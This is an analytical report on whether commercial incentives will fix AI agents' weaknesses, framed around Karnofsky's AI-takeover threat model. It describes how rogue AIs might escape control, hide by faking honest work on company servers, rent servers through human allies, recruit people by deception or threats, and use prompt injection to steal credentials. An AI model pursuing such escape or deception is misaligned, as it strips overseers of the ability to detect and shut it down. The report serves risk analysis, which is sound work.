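# Will Commercial Pressure Remove the Weaknesses of AI Agents?

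## What do AI agents lack, and why does it matter?

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that works in a loop with tools, so it can take many steps towards a goal instead of answering one question. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Companies sell agents that write software, search for information and operate other programs on a customer's behalf.

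Some writers on AI risk argue that systems no smarter than capable people could still overpower humanity, because software, unlike people, can be copied and sped up. But today's agents have weaknesses that would make this harder. They remember little from one session to the next, strangers can hijack them with a few lines of text, they have no bodies, and they run on computers that belong to somebody else. Companies are working hard to fix some of these weaknesses because customers dislike them. Whether that work would also help an AI acting against human wishes depends on what an agent consists of, where each weakness hinders it, and what counts as fixing one.

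### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a model, which consists of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns input into output. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run as many copies at once as the hardware allows. Each running copy is an instance with its own conversation or task. Ordinary use does not change the weights. What an instance learns about its task is held in its context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. A scaffold, also called a harness, is conventional software that calls the model, gives it tools such as a command line or a web search, and manages its context. Many agents also have external memory, which consists of notes, files or databases outside the weights that an agent can write in one session and read in another.

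*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a small job through Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project. The harness builds a prompt much longer than this request. It contains standing instructions, a description of every available tool, rules about which folders the agent may write to, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the user's request. The harness then sends the prompt to the server where the model runs.

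The model first returns a request to run a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, adds the file's text to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. With the file in its context, the model can request the next action, perhaps an edit. The cycle continues until the model produces a message telling the user that it has added the diagram, without requesting another tool. If the user then complains that something is missing from the diagram, the harness sends everything again: the original request, the file, the actions, the first answer and the complaint.

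Codex sends the whole conversation with each request because it treats requests as stateless, meaning that the server doesn't need to keep anything between calls. The assistant appears to remember what it did two minutes ago because the harness supplies the transcript again each time. The transcript keeps growing, and an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, enough to fill the context window. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it, replacing it with a shorter version.

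External memory is useful only for jobs longer than this one. Anthropic describes an agent that played Pokémon over thousands of game steps and kept notes, including tallies of its training, maps of explored regions, and attacks that had worked against particular opponents. After each reset of the context window, the agent read the notes and carried on without having to work all this out again.

These parts can be in different places and have different owners. The command-line version of Codex runs its harness on the user's own machine and normally calls a model on OpenAI's servers. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which the company runs the harness as well as the model, keeps a durable log of each session outside the context window, and stores access credentials in a vault that code written by the model cannot reach. Copying the model's weights therefore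 copies only one part of a working agent.

### How AI no smarter than people could win

Holden Karnofsky made the case in 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes is Karnofsky's blog). Earlier treatments had relied on superintelligence, an AI so far beyond human ability that it could invent decisive weapons or manipulate anyone. Karnofsky sets that aside and imagines a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. The essay also assumes, for the sake of argument, that such systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves the question of why they would for later. From there the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

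1. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system can immediately run an enormous number of copies.
2. The copies earn money and do research. They buy more hardware and learn to use it more efficiently, and their numbers grow.
3. They coordinate, mostly behaving well until they see a real chance of success.
4. They obtain property and servers that humans cannot shut down.
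5. From that refuge they build or seize enough military power to defeat everyone else.

The opening claim about numbers is simple arithmetic. Karnofsky adapts figures from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and supposes that training takes 10^30 computing operations, while running one copy takes 10^14 per second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough for the developer to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

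These inputs were guesses about a system arriving around 2036, and hardware has advanced faster than that. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the computing hardware produced over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Epoch AI, which published their work, gives a narrower range in *Economic impact of AI*, where it estimates that memory chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. So Karnofsky's order of magnitude looks about right, and looks likely to be reached before 2036. But these estimates cover the whole world's hardware, while Karnofsky assumed that a single developer would run all the copies. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. A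 population of that size would have many owners and run on several rival models, which makes the assumption that the copies coordinate harder to defend.

Having more agents also doesn't automatically give them more power. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argued that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work, coordinating it and combining the results. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, also doubts that running many agents in parallel will dramatically increase capability. Both objections make very fast research less likely, and therefore also rapid growth in Karnofsky's population. They weaken the central worry less, because a hundred million competent remote workers with a common purpose could be a serious problem even if their combined abilities didn't amount to genius.

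Karnofsky's essay relies on the number of AIs, but software has other advantages. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists faster and more parallel hardware, the ability to improve one's own design, and forms of co-operation that copying makes possible, such as having identical goals and passing a skill learned by one mind to all the others. Humans also have to contend with their biases. A digital mind that was only 10% faster than a human would gain more than a month of extra thinking every year.

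### Four weaknesses

Sotala also defines disadvantages as factors that would make digital minds less able than humans to achieve their goals, but says little about them. Today's agents have at least four such disadvantages.

AI agents have little lasting memory. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes the company as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". A bigger context window only partly solves this, because models recall less accurately as the window fills, which engineers call context rot. Notes help, but they have to be stored somewhere, and people can read them. Karnofsky argues that this weakness blocks the long, quiet coordination that would come before an uprising. Copies of one model might all form the same intention without memory, since they share the same weights, but they could not know what the others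 had done, whom they had recruited or where the money was unless one instance left a record for the next.

They are also easy to mislead. An agent receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same prompt, so a web page or an email can contain text that the model treats as an order, which security researchers call prompt injection. Anthropic gives an example from an early design of its hosted service, which ran the model's code in the same container as access credentials. If an attacker's hidden text got the model to read its own environment, the attacker could obtain the credentials, start new sessions and give them work. This weakness obstructs coordination, and it would make a refuge hard to hold. A hidden population that trades, hires and recruits has to read messages from outsiders, some of whom will be its enemies, and because copies of a model share its flaws, a text that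 misleads one will probably mislead many.

Without a body, an AI agent cannot make the final move from money and servers to physical force. It can order a server but cannot carry one into a building, guard the door or work in a weapons factory. Karnofsky replies that AIs could recruit human allies by deception, threats or honest promises, and could operate robots and military equipment from a distance. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who attack civilisation using only the Internet, which most people would find alarming. The comparison is persuasive about theft, fraud and propaganda but weaker on force, because every human ally can refuse, make mistakes or talk to the police, and AIs would need machines they can operate remotely.

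Finally, agents depend on infrastructure that other people own. Models need chips, electricity and cooling, and the owner of a data centre can switch them off. This weakness makes the safe refuge harder to secure, and AIs would need that refuge before the military step could start. Karnofsky concedes that the off switch would hinder hostile AIs, but he takes little comfort from it. Human allies could rent servers in their own names, so that on paper an AI headquarters would be human property. Or the AIs could exploit security holes in a company's systems and pretend to be doing honest work.

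Without access to legitimate hardware, such a population would be smaller as well as less safe. Sotala estimated that a digital mind could run 12,000 copies of itself by hacking into ordinary computers, supposing that it was as good as the best malware authors of the time and that computers had become a hundred times faster. Karnofsky's calculation gives about 25,000 times as many. The two figures rest on different assumptions and neither deserves much weight on its own, but the gap suggests that the argument from numbers depends heavily on data centres that somebody has paid for.

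Customers often complain that agents forget things or get hijacked, but rarely that they have an off switch, so there is no reason to expect all four weaknesses to fade at the same rate.

### What it means to fix a weakness

When a company announces that its agents no longer have some flaw, its engineers may have fixed the product without changing the model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window. Anthropic compensated by adding context resets to the harness, the software around the model, but the tendency remained in the weights. When Anthropic ran a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, in the same harness, the behaviour was gone. This time the fix was in the model itself, which made the resets unnecessary.

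In a third sense, which matters more for catastrophe, a weakness is gone even for a copy that no longer has its developer's support. If both sets of weights ended up on rented machines, without Anthropic's harness or maintenance, the Sonnet copy would go back to finishing early until somebody rebuilt the resets, but the Opus copy would not. Fixes for memory and robustness also differ in whether they travel with the weights. A session log on the provider's servers stays behind, and so does a vault that keeps credentials away from a hijacked model. How much a copied model would lack, and how quickly it could replace what it lacked, varies a good deal from part to part. The harness that Bolin describes, for example, is open source.

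The key moment in Karnofsky's argument is when AIs escape their owners' control. Until then, people who notice trouble can shut the systems down. A rogue AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not authorise and resists correction. Once it escapes, it has a refuge but loses the engineers who patched its flaws and the company that stored its notes and paid for its electricity. An improvement that customers enjoy therefore brings the catastrophe closer only if an escaped copy keeps it or can rebuild it.

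Karnofsky's own appendix describes one exception, AIs that fake honest work on a company's servers. Because they have not left, they keep the harness, the memory store, the defences against hijacking and the power supply for as long as the deception lasts, and an ordinary product fix is good enough for them. But the company still logs their activity and can switch them off, so their safety depends entirely on nobody finding out.

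This report calls a weakness temporary if engineering of a kind already under way is shrinking it and no known barrier would halt that progress before the weakness stops blocking its step in Karnofsky's argument. A weakness is fundamental if it follows from something that more money and effort would not change, such as a mathematical limit or computers' need for a physical location and electricity. To overcome a temporary weakness, an agent would need only to become about as reliable as people, who run armies even though they forget things and fall for fraud. A weakness can also be temporary in the commercial product but last much longer in a stolen copy of the same model. In that case, whether Karnofsky's argument holds depends on the stolen copy.

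## Which weaknesses do companies have a reason to fix?

No weakness of AI agents will shrink unless somebody works on it, and the companies that sell agents pay for much of that work. The usual case for expecting progress is therefore an economic one:

1. A flaw costs customers money. If an agent forgets last week's instructions, someone has to repeat them, and if it makes mistakes, someone has to check its work.
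2. Customers notice the cost and prefer a product that has less of the flaw.
3. Rival companies compete to sell that product.
4. Since a fix will bring in revenue, the companies spend money and computing power on finding one.

If the research succeeds, the flaw shrinks. Nobody in this chain needs an opinion about rogue AI.

### What reliability is worth

Companies can have a strong incentive to make agents more reliable, because small errors add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and one uncorrected error ruins the task, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. A 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time at 99% per step, and about 90% of the time at 99.9%. The same improvement matters much less on a ten-step task, where it raises success from about 90% to 99%. So the longer the tasks companies want to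 sell agents for, the more they gain from removing the last few errors.

The formula is a simplification. A programming agent can run tests and fix its own mistakes, so p should count only the errors it fails to catch. Errors also cluster on hard tasks, so more easy tasks are completed without errors than the formula implies. But the basic point still holds after both corrections, and it explains why an agent can look impressive in a demonstration and still be hard to leave unsupervised on a long job.

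Current models still make errors of this kind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Google researchers built from tasks most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each original question had to be simple to state, solvable without expertise and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four tries. The researchers grouped each question with close variants into families of four, making 544 prompts in total, and tested 18 models on them.

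The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 86%. Each of the five solved every family when one success in several tries was enough, so even the strongest models sometimes fail at tasks they can do. The 86% doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong.

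Unreliability was the concern about AI that respondents raised most often in an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The Princeton team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of agent tasks, one in customer service and one in general research using the web and files. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, and made some of the tools fail on purpose. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none in general research. Reliability should have improved faster if commercial pressure worked smoothly.

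The improvement was also uneven. Newer models broke rules less often and estimated their own success more realistically, which Rabanser and colleagues take as a sign that developers had trained for those qualities. Consistency between runs barely improved, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Models newer than those in the study may do better. Still, two years of strong demand had not been enough to fix the flaw customers complained about most.

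### Where the argument can fail

Customers have to notice a flaw before they will pay for a product without it. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a flaw that customers couldn't see. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had been predicting something that a doctor already knew. A hospital comparing products by their test scores would have had no reason to prefer a rival.

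Sometimes the buyer knows about a flaw but doesn't care, because it harms someone else. An agent that sends a thousand misleading emails, for example, may still make money for the firm that runs it. Kolt (2024) argues that AI developers underinvest in safety because they are under pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to pay for the harm their systems do to society.

A workaround may also be cheaper than a fix. Programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants that were still unreliable, because a person could review the code before it took effect. An agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten can be a useful assistant, even if nobody would let it run unattended. Limiting an agent's use is another workaround. Stathopoulos and Smith (*This Week in AI*, November 2026) described businesses that were giving agents more abilities while restricting where they could act. Such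 measures reduce the pressure to fix the underlying weakness.

Or the fix may cost too much. Companies often improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, which uses more computing power. On the Google test, this helped far less with pictures than with text, and 73% of the wrong answers came from mistakes in visual perception. A company could spend heavily on extra reasoning about pictures and see little improvement.

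Finally, law and liability can give companies a reason to act against their customers' wishes. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules introduced circuit breakers that halt trading, even though traders had been paying for speed. A law could likewise require companies to keep an agent's logs readable or its off switch working, even if customers would do without either. Liability can also give a company a reason to fix weaknesses that harm outsiders, by making it pay for harm it would otherwise ignore.

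### Two kinds of weakness

A customer-visible weakness is a flaw that makes a product worse for its buyers, so fixing it brings in money. A safety-backstop weakness is a limitation that would help people notice, limit or stop a rogue AI. Customers may or may not mind that limitation, so a single weakness can fit both definitions.

| Weakness | Cost to customers | Help against a rogue AI | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
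| Slow replies | Time spent waiting | Very little | Customer-visible only |
| Forgetting between sessions | Repeated instructions and repeated work | Long secret plans are hard to continue | Both |
| Being hijacked by hostile text | Stolen data, unauthorised actions | Outsiders can disrupt or redirect it | Both |
| Reasoning that people can read | Almost none | People may see a plan before the AI acts on it | Safety-backstop only |
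| Flaws shared by all copies | Little beyond the flaw itself | A method that stops one copy may stop them all | Safety-backstop only |

The distinction between weaknesses that bother customers and weaknesses that would hinder a rogue AI is not entirely sharp. Slow replies would hinder a rogue AI slightly, but a model that takes twenty seconds to write a page is already much faster than a person. Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and customers pay for that computation and wait for it to finish.

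Unreliability is another weakness that companies have a reason to fix and that makes it harder for an AI to stay hidden. Suppose a hidden AI has to take 10,000 actions without giving itself away. If each action has a 99.9% chance of not exposing it, its chance of getting through all of them is less than one in 20,000. At 99.99%, the chance is about 37%. A real plan could survive some mistakes, because people miss most odd behaviour and the AI could explain some of it away. Still, the extra reliability that lets a customer leave an agent alone for a week would also make a long deception much easier to sustain.

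The weaknesses that matter most are those that make agents less useful to customers but also help people stop a rogue AI, because the industry's best-funded engineers may remove these safeguards in the ordinary course of business. Other commercial improvements, such as faster replies, don't change the danger much. Companies earn nothing by fixing a weakness that matters only for safety, so it will probably disappear only as a side effect of other work. But they have every reason to fix forgetting and vulnerability to hijacking, and hardly anyone has a reason to object. Safety advocates also want agents to resist hijacking, because criminals can exploit the ones that don't. A regulator who asked a company to leave its agents vulnerable, in case someone needed to hijack a rogue AI, would be asking it to expose its customers to theft.

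But customers pay for a result and rarely care how the company achieves it. If building a password vault is a cheaper way to prevent theft than making a model that hostile text can't fool, the company will build the vault. A stolen copy of the model's weights wouldn't include the vault, so hostile text could still fool the model into giving up passwords.

### Do customers want the dangerous kind of agent?

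The argument so far concerns particular flaws, but a broader version holds that commercial pressure leads towards dangerous systems in general, because the abilities that make an AI dangerous also make it useful. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out this version at length in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), before today's agents existed. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make plans using a model of the world, and understand it well enough to work out what they would gain from more power over people.

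Carlsmith's main reason for expecting companies to build systems that can plan is that they would be very useful. To sell a product, run an experiment or win an election, somebody has to predict the results of different actions and choose between them. A system that can't do this leaves the planning to its user. Planning might also emerge without anybody asking for it, because the cheapest way to train a capable system produces it. Similarly, Carlsmith argues, if flammable wood makes the cheapest tables, companies have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones.

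But Carlsmith qualifies this argument, because people have a poor record of predicting that a machine will need some ability just because humans use it for the same task. Self-driving cars, for example, manage with little broad understanding of what is happening around them. A company could also split up a chief executive's planning, with one system proposing plans, another predicting their effect on earnings and a third predicting whether human judges would find them legal and ethical. People could do some of these jobs themselves to keep a check on the process, but Carlsmith expects pressure to remove those people as the machines get faster and humans slow the process down.

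Katja Grace, a researcher who studies arguments about AI risk, accepts that customers will pay for goal-directed systems of some kind but doubts that they will be the dangerous kind. The worry about AI taking control applies best to a system that consistently pursues one objective and takes every opportunity to advance it. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) contrasts this with a system that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It forecasts sales and makes plans, but it doesn't develop technology to manipulate everybody's brain, because nothing in its design leads it to look for such methods. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace expects buyers of AI to feel the same, and to pay less for a system whose values they cannot check. Most customers also want results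 within months or years, so developers have little reason to train systems that plan for the next century.

This is a good objection to the claim that the market will produce an AI that wants to take over. It is a much weaker objection to the claim about weaknesses, because Grace's obedient Walmart planner would still be a better product with a good memory and resistance to hijacking. If she is right, companies will still fix the weaknesses in the overlap, but fewer systems will exist that would misuse the improvements. Her argument also depends on buyers being able to tell a trustworthy system from one that only appears trustworthy, and buyers can be badly wrong about what they have bought, as they were with the sepsis tool. Grace herself expects the market to settle on more agency than is best for society, because some of the side effects will harm other people.

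Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the same commercial pressure will also lead companies to buy safeguards. A poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, so they expect companies to invest in monitoring, circuit breakers and strict limits on what each system can access. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. They concede that races to the bottom have been common where companies could shift the costs of poor safety onto others, as in American steamboats, mines and meatpacking. Regulation ended those races by making the companies bear the costs. They also expect adoption to be slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences, which would give regulators time. Their essay leaves out military AI, a large omission for an argument about catastrophe.

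Scott Alexander disputes much of this in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control would be enough without alignment (making AI systems' aims match their developers'). The evidence on speed is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor report in their essay that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours. Those figures are now old, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their work with Rabanser that coding assistants have since spread quickly. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) maintained that the framework still holds unless a discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems that improve themselves.

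They are probably right that companies will buy safeguards wherever their own customers would suffer without them. But the safeguards they describe mostly surround the model and belong to the company that runs it. These safeguards could make it much harder for an AI to escape, but they would do little about one that had already escaped. By then, the same companies might have given it a better memory and fewer exploitable flaws.

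### Driverless cars and SQL injection

Driverless cars show how commercial pressure deals with a flaw that everyone knows about. At first the cars couldn't drive safely, which no passenger could overlook. In March 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across about 150 miles of desert. None finished, and the best covered less than eight miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless car project, didn't open rides without a safety driver to the general public in Phoenix until 2020.

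The service has grown a lot since then. By September 2026 Waymo was operating in 14 US cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The following month it let anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa hail a ride (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). In California it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, a record for the company, according to data from the state's regulator (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The cars can evidently do the job, but nearly half the miles had no passenger, so the business may still need to improve.

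Waymo's riskier rivals did worse. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and the company later gave up its driverless unit. General Motors' Cruise lost its permission to carry passengers without a driver in California in 2023, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the next year. Narayanan and Kapoor think that Waymo's caution helped it win, and they contrast driving with social media, where it is much harder to prove that a product caused a particular harm. Four companies, counting Tesla, are a small sample, but the explanation is plausible because it is obvious who is responsible for a crash, and a regulator could take away that company's licence.

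Software agents should improve faster than self-driving cars did. The cars took two decades partly because every round of learning on real roads put lives at risk, whereas an agent that books the wrong hotel does little harm. Companies can also sell a half-reliable programming agent to people who check its work, and use the revenue to improve it, but they couldn't do the same with a half-reliable driverless taxi.

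SQL injection, a way of attacking websites, is a less encouraging precedent. SQL is the language that many programs use to give commands to a database. Suppose a website asks for your name and pastes whatever you type into a command that looks up your account. If you type a fragment of SQL instead of your name, the database may treat it as part of the command and return everybody's records. Jeff Forristal, a security researcher, described the technique in the hacker magazine Phrack in December 1998.

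Programmers first tried to filter out suspicious characters, but attackers kept finding ways around the filters. The lasting fix was to change how programs send commands. In a parameterised query, the program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and the database interprets the command before it receives the value for the blank. The database therefore treats that value only as data, even if it looks like SQL. The fix is cheap and works when programmers use it properly.

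Software companies don't always apply the fix for SQL injection. In May 2023 criminals used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. In March 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA were still urging software companies to eliminate such flaws. Programmers have to apply the fix to every query in every program, including old code they are reluctant to change. Buyers can't easily see whether they have done so, and many of the people whose records leak never chose the software.

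Prompt injection exploits the same mixing of commands and data in an agent's prompt, but so far language models have no guaranteed equivalent of the blank in a parameterised query. Companies can build some separation between commands and data into the software around the model, for instance by letting one program read the email and another control the money.

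## Can agents remember from one session to the next?

Companies have mostly dealt with forgetting by giving agents external memory rather than updating the model's weights, which is a separate line of work. Agents with external memory are now fairly good at recalling facts about a customer, but much worse at using past experience to improve at a job.

*Learning to Remember*, a survey of the field by Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), explains that memory takes more than a long context window or a search tool. A memory system also needs a way to choose what to keep, settle conflicts between records, and delete what is wrong or out of date.

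### How a fact gets from one chat to the next

Suppose that in May you tell an assistant that you are going to Singapore for work in July and would like to photograph wildlife on your free days. Memory systems differ in their details, but Dai, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *RecMem*, describe one fully enough to follow the trip through it:

1. The software saves your message and the assistant's reply, along with the time.
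2. A small model turns the exchange into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The software compares two vectors a and b by their cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point exactly the same way and lower when they diverge.
3. If a summary on the same subject already exists, a language model merges the new exchange into it. Otherwise the software counts the earlier exchanges whose similarity to the new one is at least 0.7. Once there are five, the language model writes a summary of the whole group. After a few conversations about flights, hotels and lenses, the store contains a short account of your trip.
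4. Summaries lose details, so when the language model writes a new one it also rereads the original exchanges and saves precise facts, such as the name of the hotel, as separate entries. It checks them against the facts already in the store and updates any that have changed.
5. In June you ask what to pack. The software turns your question into a vector and fetches the closest entries, by default ten exchanges, five summaries and ten facts.
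6. The software adds these entries to the prompt, and the model can recommend light clothes without asking where you are going.

Many systems run a language model on every exchange as it arrives, which wastes money because most exchanges will never matter again. Dai and colleagues built a system that waits until a subject has come up repeatedly before running the model. This cut the cost of building the memory by up to 87%, and the system still answered questions more accurately than the three they compared it with.

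A similarity search doesn't take into account that the trip is over. If you ask for a dinner recommendation in August, an old entry about restaurants in Singapore matches the question as closely as it did in July. A new conversation about the trip could lead the system to correct the entry, but few people tell an assistant that they have come home. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which uses the Singapore trip as an example, describes a background process that changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip ends.

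### ChatGPT's memory since 2024

OpenAI first gave ChatGPT a memory in April 2024, with a feature called saved memories. It added an entry to a list when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking ChatGPT to remember a trip in July. OpenAI now compares using it to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The entries also became outdated, because ChatGPT had no good way to revise them.

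In April 2025 the company added the first version of what it calls dreaming, a background process that wrote memories from a user's past conversations, so the user no longer had to ask it to remember things. Dreaming wasn't good enough to replace the saved list, so for the next year the two worked alongside each other. OpenAI announced a rebuilt version on 4 June 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's Memory Is Getting Better, Especially If You're On The Free Tier*).

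OpenAI tests three abilities. The first is factual recall, meaning whether ChatGPT uses something the user has mentioned before. For example, if a diver asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", a good answer names parts that fit the camera the diver already owns. ChatGPT scored 41.5% with the 2024 system, 67.9% with the 2025 system and 82.8% with the 2026 one, according to AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul*. The failure rate therefore fell by about 70% in two years.

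The second test covers preferences and constraints. For example, a vegetarian asks for meal ideas without mentioning being vegetarian, and ChatGPT passes if it leaves out the meat. The 2026 system scored 71.3%. The third test uses questions whose right answer depends on how much time has passed, like the request for dinner after the trip to Singapore. The score on these rose from 9.4% in 2024 to 75.1% in 2026.

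This is much faster than the improvement in general reliability that the Princeton team found over a similar period. One likely reason is that customers can easily notice forgetting and engineers can easily test for it. Fixing it also became cheaper. OpenAI cut the computing power needed to serve dreaming to free users about fivefold, which made it affordable to offer them the feature.

Anthropic also added memory to Claude in 2025, and keeps a separate memory for each project so that details of one client's work don't turn up in another's. Google's Gemini can use earlier chats and, if the user agrees, information from other Google services such as Gmail.

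Coding agents often use something simpler, a text file in the project folder with instructions such as how to run the tests or which folders to leave alone. The file is commonly named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and the harness adds it to the prompt at the start of each session. A team can also write skill files, which set out the steps of a procedure and sometimes include small programs. At first the agent sees only a short description of each skill, and it opens the full text when a task needs it. People write many of these files, but agents can write them too, and any programmer can correct them in a text editor.

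### Does memory make agents better at their work?

OpenAI's tests measure whether an agent recalls a fact when it needs it. An agent that recalls facts well might still repeat its mistakes, so researchers have started testing whether agents do later jobs better because of earlier ones.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) puts agents through six sequences of related problems. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table and column names are deliberately obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. An agent that learns how the database works should need fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, a migration renames the tables and changes the format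 of some columns, so the agent has to discard some of what it has learned.

A strong model might do well at this without learning anything. To separate learning from plain ability, Asawa and colleagues run each system twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start each time. They then calculate the gain:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

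If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, its gain is 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. Hard questions lower both scores, so they don't distort the comparison much.

The best system in the June 2026 results had a gain of 25.4%, close to the gain in this example. The table gives the results for two models with different kinds of memory.

| What the agent carries forward | Model | Gain | Average cost of a run |
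|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| One long conversation in Claude Code, compacted as it grows | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notes that the model keeps for itself | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Facts that the Mem0 memory system extracts and retrieves | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| The whole history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| A "playbook" of lessons from the ACE memory system | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
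| Notes that the model keeps for itself | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything in the context window works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results clearly support this for the notes and the playbook, but Mem0 did just as well as the whole history with the same model. Revised scores on the test's online leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, put Mem0 ahead, at 22.4% against 18.9%. The sequences also have only 12 to 120 problems each, so keeping the whole history is often practical. An agent that worked for a company for a year would fill its context window many times over and would have to leave something out. The methods that did badly here are attempts to solve that problem.

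In late November 2026 the leaderboard still listed only the 12 systems from June, with a top gain of 24.1%. None of them used a model as recent as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which may learn more from experience. But more capable models don't necessarily learn more. Claude Opus 4.7, a larger and more expensive model than Sonnet 4.6, gained only 19.5% when given the whole history.

The order of the tasks also affects what a test can detect. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of task sequence in coding, research and language problems. The researchers designed one kind so that earlier solutions, evidence or methods would be useful later. The other kind had no such guarantee, like the sequences in many older benchmarks. The researchers scored agents on a first pass, on a second pass, and on held-out tasks that the agents hadn't seen. The held-out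 tasks matter because an agent that has only stored old answers will do well when the same questions return, but not on new ones.

Task sequences without planned connections barely distinguished good memory designs from bad ones. Connected sequences showed clearer differences in how well each design took in new lessons. On held-out tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made agents worse.

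*SCLATE* (2026) reports more favourable results from tests of ten models over 346 rounds of work. Every model scored higher with each memory set-up than with no memory. But adding a separate memory system to a harness that already had one lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases. So a company can usually improve an agent by giving it some memory, but a more elaborate system may not improve it further.

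### Taking in new lessons and keeping old ones

An agent has to absorb new information, which researchers call plasticity, and retain what it already knows, which they call stability. These goals can conflict. When the database changes halfway through its task, a stable agent still remembers that electronics prices were in cents, which helps only if they still are. A plastic agent quickly learns the new table names but may forget useful habits from the first half.

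Asawa and colleagues measure stability and plasticity separately. Stability is the gain on the first problem after a change, when the agent has only old experience to draw on. Plasticity is the gain on later problems, when the agent has also had feedback on the new conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its own notes was the most stable system, but it adapted less well. Claude Code, and agents that kept the whole history, were the most plastic. GPT-5.4 with the whole history showed almost no stability, so nearly all of its gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. Another common failure was rigidity, where agents formed a wrong idea about the database early on and kept it even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

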